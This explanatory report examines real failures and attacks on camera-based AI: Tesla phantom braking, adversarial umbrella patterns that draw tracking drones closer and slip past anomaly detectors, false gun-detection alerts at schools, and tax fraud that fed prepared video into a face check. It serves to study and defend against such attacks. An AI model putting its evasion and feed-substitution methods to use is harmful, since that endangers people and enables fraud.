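Cars also brake for objects that aren't there without being attacked. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had complained that the cars suddenly slowed while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. The press called this phantom braking, though it had nothing to do with projected images.

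NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary that closed the inquiry, describes a typical event in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

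The regulator received 1,182 reports from owners. After adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates, it counted 25,900 incidents, about one for every 27 cars. It identified no collisions or injuries.

A change of sensors may have been part of the cause. Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched this change. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

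The updates probably helped, but the decline in reports doesn't prove it. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around public events, including a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media reports. Drivers may also stop reporting a fault they have got used to. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. It added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

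The inquiry is useful for judging attacks because a fake sign or object could cause the same error. If a car at 65 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres. A driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of about 58 metres and has time to respond, whereas one following half a second behind starts with less than 15 metres. This fits NHTSA's finding that the braking did not reduce the gap enough to cause a collision. Brief, moderate braking for nothing therefore seems less dangerous than the case for giving these attacks priority implies.

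An attacker could do more harm than a shadow does. Nassi and colleagues made their Tesla stop completely, and someone with a projector could do the same in dense traffic or on a blind bend. The record of the 695,000 cars is reassuring about the average event, but not about one that an attacker times and places to cause harm.

Other ordinary failures have led to collisions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The system allegedly did not detect when poor visibility had degraded its cameras and did not warn the driver properly. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after reports of incidents and closed its preliminary stage in March 2026. As in a successful hiding attack, the car fails to detect something on the road, but here the cause is poor visibility.

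There is no comparable count of attacks. In 2020, the abstract of *Phantom of the ADAS* stated that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild", but that doesn't rule out attacks in the six years since. The experiments described here were done on a car-park roof, on a campus road, in controlled drives past posters, in simulators and on recordings. They show that some attacks are possible, but not how often anyone would try them. Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation needs that rate, so it can't settle how much accuracy a carmaker should give up for robustness.

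A carmaker can still start with measures that reduce the harm from both kinds of error, whether the cause is a poster or a misread shadow. For example, it could limit how hard a car brakes for a sign that the car detected only briefly or that contradicts its map. Applying the same limit to pedestrians could kill someone, since a real person may also be visible for only a fraction of a second before the car has to brake.

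## An umbrella that draws tracking drones closer

Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot. They decide where to fly from the person's position and size in the picture. If a drone misjudges either, it moves wrongly, which changes the next picture it uses to steer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used this feedback loop to draw drones towards someone holding a patterned umbrella.

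### How a drone keeps its distance

The operator marks the person on a screen. A neural network, the tracker, keeps that part of the picture as a template and searches each new frame for a match. It returns several possible boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, and the drone uses the box with the highest score. The controller moves the drone to keep the box centred in the picture, and flies it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The controller ignores boxes with low confidence.

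A drone can use a person's size in the picture to judge distance, because a person twice as far away looks half as tall. Suppose a person is 120 pixels tall in the picture when the drone is 10 metres away. At d metres, their height is 1,200/d pixels. If the person walks on until they are 12 metres away, the box around them shrinks to 100 pixels tall, and the drone flies forward until the box is 120 pixels tall again.

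Now suppose that the person stands still, but a pattern makes the tracker report a box half as tall as it should be:

| Distance | Person's true height | Reported height | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 120 pixels | 60 pixels | Flies forward |
| 7.5 m | 160 pixels | 80 pixels | Flies forward |
| 5 m | 240 pixels | 120 pixels | Holds its position |
| 4 m | 300 pixels | 150 pixels | Backs away |

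The drone settles at 5 metres, half its original distance. If the tracker reports a share r of the true height, the drone stops where r × 1,200/d = 120, which gives:

final distance = r × initial distance

The feedback that brings a drone back after a gust of wind here brings it to the wrong place and keeps it there.

Xie and colleagues derive the same relation, with an added factor for the difference in size between the umbrella and the person. Their derivation uses lengths, but elsewhere they measure the shrinkage by the box's area and still conclude that halving the area halves the distance. A box with half the area is about 71% as tall, so in the example the drone would stop at about 7.1 metres. This doesn't affect their flight results, because they measured those distances directly.

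### Why the pattern must keep working

The reported box has to shrink to a twentieth of the true height to bring the drone from 10 metres to half a metre. A pattern that always halves the height would bring it only to 5 metres. If the pattern stopped working altogether at 7 metres, the tracker would report the true height of 171 pixels and the drone would back away. Unlike a car that remembers road signs, a drone has to find a moving person again in every frame, so the attack can fail at one moment and recover at the next.

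Xie and colleagues therefore designed some patterns to work over a series of distances. As the camera comes closer, the tracker picks up finer detail and settles on an ever smaller part of the umbrella. When they filmed printed umbrellas with a phone, the reported share fell with distance for these progressive patterns but stayed nearly constant for the simpler ones, because with those the tracker stayed on the same part of the umbrella.

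### A known tracker on a drone that did not fly

In the first stage, Xie and colleagues built their own drone and ran four public trackers on it. This was a white-box test, since they had prepared each pattern on the tracker it was meant to fool. They report a 100% success rate, but for safety and easier measurement the drone was not flying. Someone carried it forward by hand until the tracker's reported box was as large as at the start.

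The researchers set three maximum final distances: 9 metres for capture with a net gun, 6 metres for an attack on the drone's sensors and 0.5 metres for a crash. The runs started at seven distances from 6 to 12 metres. If these were evenly spaced, four of the seven runs already met the 9-metre limit before the umbrella was opened, so the 100% success rate for capture is weak evidence that the umbrella drew the drone closer.

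The result for a crash is much stronger. Both progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every run, while the four simpler patterns never did. But seven successes out of seven are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%. The drone was also carried by hand, so momentum, delay and wind did not affect its movement, and the person and place were the same as in the videos used to prepare the patterns.

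A digital test gives some idea of how much that last condition matters. It measured how often the tracker confidently reported a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over strict and lenient limits for confidence and size. The progressive patterns scored 53.6% with familiar people and places, and 34.0% when both were new.

### Three drones on sale

In the second stage, Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones whose trackers they did not know. They flew each one ten times and estimated the final distance from the drone's height and markers on the ground.

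| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The dashes mark limits the drone already met at the start. The Neo and the X1 normally follow a person at about 2 metres, so someone with a net gun could catch them without an umbrella.

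These rates are rough, because with ten flights, a result of 60% fits a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. They also don't show that the Mini 4 Pro is the safest of the three, because it started much farther away. To come within half a metre, its tracker would have to estimate the height at about 4% of its true value, compared with 25% for the other two. Xie and colleagues suspect that the results also differ because the lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the state of the tracking, and so chase the "shrunken" person at speed.

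Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and it carried one of the simpler patterns. In tests between public trackers, the simpler patterns also transferred better than the progressive ones, with an average score of 13.1% compared with 4.0%. An attacker who doesn't know the tracker therefore can't rely on the pattern that did best in the first stage.

Hiding the person was not enough to draw the drones closer. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, and a patterned umbrella of similar brightness also failed. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the pattern as the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. This recording is direct evidence that the shrinking box caused the approach.

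A "crash" in these results means the drone came within reach. In the demonstration with the X1, the attacker then struck it with the umbrella, although Xie and colleagues also mention some high-speed collisions. The danger to people depends mostly on the drone's weight and speed. A 250-gram drone moving as fast as the Mini 4 Pro did in the recording would have about 4 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1-kilogram bag dropped from 40 centimetres has when it lands. An impact like that could injure an eye, and propellers can cut, but a heavier drone would be far more dangerous.

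### Checks that an attacker can satisfy

A sudden jump in the tracker's box would be easy to notice, so some anomaly detectors look for boxes that don't behave like a real object. PercepGuard examines the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if their shape and movement don't look like a pedestrian's. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the results of a separate person detector and a program that estimates body posture.

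Xie and colleagues tested both detectors on recorded video, with patterns that ignored the detectors and patterns adapted to them. An adapted pattern keeps the false box in human proportions and misleads the additional programs in a consistent way from frame to frame. The boxes then look like those of a person walking away. The alarm rates, averaged over the four trackers, were:

| What the camera filmed | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
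|---|---|---|
| A person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| A pattern that ignores the detector | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| A pattern adapted to the detector | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted patterns almost completely defeated PercepGuard, and adapting them lowered the attack's score by at most about ten points. Filters for video classifiers showed the same gap between ordinary and adaptive tests.

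The result for VOGUES is less clear. Xie and colleagues count it as a failure because an ordinary umbrella sets off the alarm more often than the adapted pattern. But the adapted pattern still sets it off 14 times as often as a person without an umbrella. Whether the alarm is useful depends on how the drone responds to it. If the drone only stops approaching until the operator has looked at the picture, false alarms about umbrellas might be tolerable on a dry day, but they would make the drone nearly useless in the rain.

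A third detector, VisionGuard, checks for abrupt changes in the drone's speed. It missed the attack at every setting, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The test was small and simulated, with one attacked flight and one normal one, but the result is plausible because a gradually shrinking box makes the drone accelerate just as it would if the person were really walking away.

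### Measuring the distance another way

Better training of the tracker would address the cause, but Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training for single-object trackers. Most adversarial training aims to prevent wrong labels, and this attack doesn't change the label. One existing defence cleans the picture before tracking, but it is too slow for a drone in flight.

The controller's reliance on the box to estimate distance may be easier to change. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, suggests checking the camera against satellite positioning, motion sensors or depth sensors before the drone acts, though it says this would be hard to fit into light consumer drones. The original X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing on board to check its camera against.

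Even without another sensor, a drone could estimate the distance from its height and the downward angle of its camera:

horizontal distance = height / tan(angle)

At a height of 5 metres with the camera pointing 30 degrees down, the target is about 8.7 metres away on flat ground. If the person stands still and the drone flies to within 4 metres, the angle grows to about 51 degrees, however small the box is. If the person were actually walking away, the angle would stay about the same. Xie and colleagues did not test such a check, and hills and stairs would cause errors. But the attacker would no longer control the drone's only measure of distance.

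A fixed minimum distance would prevent most collisions if the drone could measure it reliably. It would be less effective against capture, because a net gun reaches 9 metres and many people want their drone to film them from closer than that.

Xie and colleagues told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing it. DroneXL asked DJI for comment, but its article includes no reply. Neither company appears to have announced a fix, so owners can't tell whether a later software update has changed the result.

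Tracking that is protected against patterns could still be misled in other ways. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera, so that the tracker switches to a different target. The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts on the built-in tracking of an unnamed industrial drone hovering at about 5 metres. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) describes an attack on a tracker that varies its computation with the input, much as a router does in a mixture of experts. In some of its examples, the tracker moved off the target by the second frame, but these were recorded videos, so no drone moved in response.

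### Would anyone notice?

Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States about the umbrella. They first showed participants a video of a crowd in dry weather in which one person held an umbrella. Of the participants, 58% had not noticed the umbrella, and 79% did not find it abnormal to use one when it isn't raining. When participants compared the patterned umbrella with eight ordinary ones, 10 of the 200 chose it as the most suspicious, and only three thought someone might use it for something illegal.

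The attack is probably less discreet than the study makes it look. In the flights, it worked better when the attacker crouched behind the umbrella and pointed it at the drone, which would attract more attention than a person walking in a crowd. Being noticed by the operator also matters more than being noticed by passers-by, because the operator can watch the tracking box close on the umbrella and take over the controls. An operator who is flying several drones or looking elsewhere might not notice.

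### When the attacker is the person being watched

In most attacks on video models, the attacker endangers other people, but here the attacker is the person the drone is following, who may be escaping from the police or a stalker. The university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026), mentions both possibilities and quotes Xie as saying that the use of such drones in public or by the police "should be reconsidered".

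The evidence for police and border drones is indirect, since all three commercial drones were consumer models. Xie and colleagues designed the attack for drones that follow people from within 20 metres, and their filmed tests suggest that some patterns might work at 30 or 40. They mention a police drone with a 65-times zoom that can read a number plate from about 250 metres. Even if that drone halved its distance, it would still be far beyond the reach of a net. A police force can also send a second drone or an officer, which limits what a suspect gains by disabling the first drone.

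A stalker is more likely to use a consumer drone, so the tests are closer to that case. Chen, one of the researchers, calls the discovery "a double-edged sword" in an interview with Magill (2026), in *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, and says it could lead to products that protect people from being followed. A captured drone might also help identify its pilot. But the victim would need to notice the stalker's drone, have the right umbrella at hand and let the drone come closer. In four of ten flights, the Mini 4 Pro did not come within range of a net. The method is unreliable as protection, and an ordinary umbrella already hides a face without drawing the drone in.

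The break-even calculation of Raff and colleagues treats every successful attack as a loss. But an attack that thwarts a tracking drone's operator may make the person below safer, and a manufacturer can't know in advance on which flights this will happen. If DJI made its trackers resistant to adversarial patterns, stalkers who bought the drone would benefit along with its other customers. Making the drone reliably keep a minimum distance from people would be easier to justify, because it would prevent collisions no matter who was flying. Fixed surveillance cameras raise the same conflict between the operator and the person being watched, but without the risk of collision.

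## Gun detection on school cameras

Several American companies sell software that searches the video from school security cameras for guns. A false alert can send armed police to a school. In 2025, such software gave no warning of a shooting at a school in Nashville, and it mistook a packet of crisps in Maryland and a clarinet in Florida for guns. No account of these events suggests that anyone attacked the software, but the events show what a wrong output can lead to and how well human reviewers catch one.

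### From the camera to the police

Schools usually look at security footage only after an incident, whereas gun detection software analyses live video. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the software labels each object in a frame and sends any picture with a suspected gun to a remote centre, where a person checks it. If that person agrees, the system alerts the police. The main suppliers include Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes. Walk-through scanners at school entrances, such as Evolv's, are a different kind of product.

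The people who check possible gun detections vary by supplier and school district. ZeroEyes (2026) employs military and police veterans, who alert the police and the school once they judge a threat to be valid. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff look at the picture first and pass on anything that resembles a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The school district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert. They call the police only if they validate it, under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

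Nobody seems to have an independent count of how many schools use this software. Undark reports that data are limited but that it is believed to be in hundreds of school buildings. Omnilert itself counts more than 600 schools in 50 districts. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes operates in 43 states and in dozens of Florida school districts.

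Evidence that the software prevents shootings is also scarce. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on its limits, told Undark that the detection algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in practice. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where the software identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes claims more than 1,000 detections, but that total includes both real and fake guns. These counts don't show how many guns the software missed or whether finding the others prevented any harm.

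### Antioch: no alert

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. The school's Omnilert software did not detect the pistol.

The school district and Omnilert explained this differently. The district's spokesman said the next day that the shooter had been too far away, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert said in a statement to WPLN (*He survived the Antioch High shooting*) that the gun was never in view of a camera running the software. The district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert also believes the student kept the gun hidden until he started shooting.

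If the shooter was too far away, the gun may have been in the picture but too small to recognise, which would be a limit of the camera and the model. If the gun was out of view, no model could have detected it. A model resistant to adversarial perturbations would not have done better in either case.

The cafeteria camera later produced an alert when police officers drew their guns, and Omnilert cites this as proof that the system was working. The alert shows that the software was running and could recognise a gun, but not how far away a gun can be before the software misses it.

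Even a camera pointing the right way might not have helped much. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Musa that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and that an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds. If the gun first became visible when the shooting began, a response that took the full 20 seconds would have started three seconds after the last shot. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues more generally that shooters usually take out a hidden gun very shortly before they use it. Fraser replies that an alert at least gives the police the attacker's exact location. The software has more time to help if someone first carries a gun openly across a car park or along a corridor.

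*Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* (Landymore) reports that more than a year later, Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. His lawyer calls the missing alert a failure of the technology, which Omnilert denies. The district has since put the software on more cameras and added Evolv's system in all its middle and high schools. Adding cameras reduces blind spots but also creates more opportunities for false alerts.

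### Kenwood: an alert that officials had cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers approved the alert. The times below come from the school district, except the dispatch time, which comes from a later lawsuit.

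| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a county police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:21 pm | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Several officers pointed their guns at Allen, then handcuffed and searched him. They found only the crisp packet. The district's reviewers had recognised the mistake within two minutes, and the police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

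Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published the findings of its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the picture. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal told them she noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

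The office also could not confirm that the district had trained its principals in person, because there were no attendance records. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, adds that the principal had received no training on Omnilert and had written that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, the school's police officer passed on a message that already expressed doubt.

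Investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. They also warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved (WMAR-2 News, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). The district accepted the recommendations.

The inspector general and Omnilert disagree about what set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general's office attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand and said the software had not identified the packet itself as a threat. An outsider can't tell from the picture which explanation is right, because a neural network may react to features that a person would ignore.

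The office found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software examines moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, since Allen is Black. The office's reasoning, as the Banner reports it, doesn't fully settle the matter, because a model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. A stronger test would compare the rates of false alerts between groups.

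Four current and former students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several police officers. The court has not yet ruled, so the following are only allegations:

- The alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.
- Officers forced all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, as Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that the police detained all four but searched only one.
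- The officers who responded had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

The students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that she had missed it. The difference affects who was at fault, but in both accounts the cancellation failed to stop the police. Omnilert has apologised to the students and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

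Nobody was shot, but someone could have been. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the students for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem". Allen's grandfather says Allen is now in therapy.

### Oviedo: a clarinet and a second look

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day and carrying a clarinet. According to the police report, which WKMG obtained (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025), he held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown.

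According to a news account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an officer searched classrooms without finding a gunman. Dispatchers then looked at the picture more closely and told him that the rifle might be a musical instrument. He found the student in the band room, where students were hiding.

ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm an alert before it reaches the police, and Jacobs concludes that this step apparently failed at Oviedo. The police there received a false alert, which dispatchers corrected later. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but the people who acted on it did not get the message. Better reviewers might have prevented the lockdown in Florida, while Baltimore County mainly needed a more reliable way to communicate a cancellation.

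The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests the student may have been imitating a rifle on purpose, but not that he was trying to set off the software. Unlike an adversarial perturbation that people can't notice, the picture could mislead people as well as the model.

### Why almost every alert can be false

A gun detector can be right nearly every time and still produce mostly false alerts if guns are rare enough. As an invented example, suppose the cameras in a large district record 100 million sightings of people in a year, and a gun is visible in ten of them. The software detects 90% of visible guns and raises a false alert in one of every 25,000 sightings without a visible gun.

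| | Sightings | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A gun is visible | 10 | 9 |
| No gun is visible | 99,999,990 | About 4,000 |

Only 9 of about 4,009 alerts, or 0.2%, involve a gun, even though the software correctly ignores 99.996% of the sightings without one. In general:

share of alerts that are real = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of sightings in which a gun is visible, s is the share of visible guns that the software detects, and f is the rate of false alerts when no gun is visible. Detecting all ten guns would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.22% to 0.25%. Cutting the false-alert rate to a tenth would raise the share of real alerts to 2.2%. Half of the alerts would be real only if the software made no more than one false alert in about 11 million sightings without a gun.

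Human review improves the result but may not be enough. If a reviewer approved all nine real alerts and mistakenly approved 1% of the false ones, the police would receive 49 alerts a year, 40 of them false. If a second reviewer made mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, a false alert would reach the police only about once every two and a half years. But two people looking at the same misleading picture are likely to make the same mistake. The reviewers would also see about 445 alerts for each real gun, which could make them too quick to dismiss a real one.

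Baltimore County's records fit this pattern. Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required alerting the police. The students' complaint describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The two statements aren't quite equivalent, because some alerts may show a real gun that requires no response, such as a police officer's.

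The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. If that is right, each of the 9,500 cameras counted by the inspector general produces one about every 26 months on average. A school might therefore find the software reliable even though the district's safety office deals with false alerts every day.

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that Baltimore County's superintendent defended the software by saying its job was to signal an alert and let people check it. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a gun for review because missing a real one is the worst outcome. Setting the threshold this way is reasonable if a false alert takes only a minute of a reviewer's time, but much harder to defend if the alert also goes to people who might act before the review is complete.

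### What a deliberate attack would change

The three events show that a wrong label on a school camera can lead to an armed response, which supports part of the case for giving these attacks priority. An attacker who caused a false alert might create the same danger as the crisp packet did. We can't learn from these events how easily someone could fool the software, how often anyone would try or whether the attempt would succeed.

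Human review offers some protection against such an attack. If a digital perturbation too small for people to notice made the model label an empty hand as a gun, the reviewer would still see an empty hand and could cancel the alert. To mislead the reviewer too, an attacker would have to make the picture look like a gun to a person. This protection is incomplete because the police can still act on an alert that reviewers have rejected, as happened at Kenwood.

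There is no such protection when the software misses a gun. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its monitoring centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. Its analysts can therefore correct a false alert but cannot notice a gun that the software missed. Making the model more robust would be most useful here, but only when a gun is in view of a camera that runs the software, so it would not have helped at Antioch.

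Wang et al. and Plinskiy et al. both cite surveillance as a reason for concern, but neither group tested a gun detector or a product used in a school. Their results on action clips are also hard to apply to gun detectors, which look for an object in a frame and don't have to recognise an action.

The tests on commercial cars are a closer comparison, because a sign reader also searches frames for one kind of object. In those tests, published sticker designs rarely hid a road sign. Gun detectors may be similarly hard to attack from outside, but they use different models, cameras and rules for raising an alert. Only a test on the product itself could show whether they are, and a supplier could run one without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

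Adversarial training could also make ordinary failures more common. Suppose it doubled the rate of false alerts in the invented example, from one in 25,000 sightings to one in 12,500. The model's accuracy would fall by only 0.004 percentage points, but reviewers would have to check about 8,000 false alerts a year instead of 4,000. A school using Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation would therefore need separate costs for false alerts and missed guns.

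A district could first ask its supplier how many alerts it has received, how many showed a real gun and how many led to a police response. Seminole County, which includes Oviedo, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 but gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats. Without these numbers, a district can't tell whether a more robust model would be an improvement.

The procedures around the model are probably easier to fix. A district could send unreviewed alerts only to reviewers, and make sure that cancellations reach everyone who received the alert. Police dispatchers could also look closely at the picture before officers arrive; in Oviedo, they corrected the mistake only after an officer had searched classrooms. These measures would reduce the harm from a false alert whether the cause was a crisp packet or an attacker. They would not help if someone replaced the camera's signal with other video, because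 reviewers and dispatchers would be looking at the same false video that the software analysed.

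## Face-verification fraud with substituted video

Criminals in Shanghai got past a tax system's face check by replacing a phone camera's signal with prepared video. The harm was financial, not physical, but the fraud may be the clearest evidence that criminals attack deployed video recognition systems. It also raises the question of whether adversarial robustness should be a priority, because the criminals needed no optimised perturbation.

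### What the criminals took

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, records the case as a camera hijack in ATLAS, its public database of attacks on AI systems. According to the record, two people gained access to the local tax system, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) describes the case as an "adversarial attack" that caused losses of over $77 million.

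Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. This is the total written on the invoices, not what the criminals received. Companies can use such invoices to claim tax rebates they aren't owed, as Yicai Global's *Tax, Finance Experts Suspected as Shanghai Cracks USD830 Million Fake Invoices Case* explains in connection with another fraud. At an illustrative tax rate of 13%, the invoices would support false claims of 65 million yuan, about $10 million. The prosecutors don't appear to have published the state's actual loss or the criminals' income.

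MITRE's figure probably comes from the same 500 million yuan, converted at a slightly different exchange rate. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* converts 70,000 yuan into $10,836, and at that rate 500 million yuan is about $77.4 million. Biometric Update, a trade news site, also treated the value of the invoices as the pair's takings when it wrote that they had allegedly "netted" 500 million yuan.

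The dates are better supported. The South China Morning Post gives the suspects' surnames as Wu and Zhou and cites a January 2021 notice about their prosecution. The slides for *The Living Dead* (2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, put the prosecution in 2020, which may be why MITRE dates the case to that year. Zhu reports that two people were jailed and fined up to 70,000 yuan for forging facial identification to issue more than 500 million yuan in false invoices. Zhu doesn't name them or say how long their sentences were, but they are almost certainly Wu and Zhou, because the district, the method and the sum all match.

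### Why the live check failed

Face verification usually checks that the face matches an identity photo and that a living person is in front of the camera. For the second check, called liveness detection, an app may ask the user to blink or turn their head. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a phone takes the pictures or video and a trusted server verifies them. The operator controls the server but not the phone, which belongs to the person whose identity is being checked.

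Write v for the video that reaches the server, m(v) for how well the face matches and l(v) for how live it looks. The server applies two thresholds, a and b:

accept if m(v) ≥ a and l(v) ≥ b

Both scores depend only on v, not on where v came from. If a prepared file had the same pixel values as a live recording, any model would give the two the same scores, regardless of its training. Real forgeries differ from live video, so a good model can catch some of them, but better forgeries have fewer differences to detect.

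The Shanghai criminals bought high-definition photographs of other people and turned them into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. The system received these videos while the phone's camera stayed off. It may have matched the faces correctly, since the videos could have shown the people whose identities the criminals were using, but it wrongly accepted the videos as live.

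When an attacker shows the camera a screen or a printed mask, liveness detection can look for traces of the fake, which may include a visible edge, a reflection or an unnaturally flat surface. Substituted video has no such traces because, according to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, the attacker bypasses the physical camera entirely.

Asking for random movements makes a recording less useful to an attacker. If an app asks for three movements, each chosen at random from four, a recording of three fixed movements has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. But this protection disappears if the attacker can generate video of the requested movements during the check.

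### More recent cases

A court in Changsha sentenced a man, also surnamed Wu, to one year and ten months in prison and fined him 3,000 yuan for his part in a payment fraud. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, published in August 2026, reports that he made AI-generated face videos from stolen photos and used them to reset victims' payment passwords. The case confirms that criminals still use forged faces successfully, but it is weaker evidence of feed substitution because the report doesn't describe how the videos reached the face check.

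In June 2025, China's Supreme Court published the case of a man surnamed Xu, who had bought software for bypassing face recognition and, in 2021, face images of about 130 people. According to Biometric Update, he used the software to unblock gaming accounts, earned 6,000 yuan (about $838) and went to prison for nine months.

MITRE added another case of feed substitution to ATLAS in December 2025, but it was a test. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a team from the biometrics company iProov used widely available face-swap tools to pass an identity check under a false name in a test environment. The test shows that the method still works on at least one modern system, though iProov has a commercial interest in publicising the danger because its business is biometric checks.

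There appears to be no official count of frauds that use substituted video. The convictions show that such frauds happen, but not how common they are or whether they are increasing.

### The objection from cheaper attacks

Gilmer and colleagues made an early version of the objection in 2018, when they asked whether an attacker would choose an adversarial perturbation over a method that needs no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who wanted self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down. Someone trying to get past a face check watched by a guard would do better with a good disguise than with patterned glasses, because the disguise would fool the guard too. The researchers looked for a real product that an attacker would have to fool with a change no human could detect, and found no compelling example.

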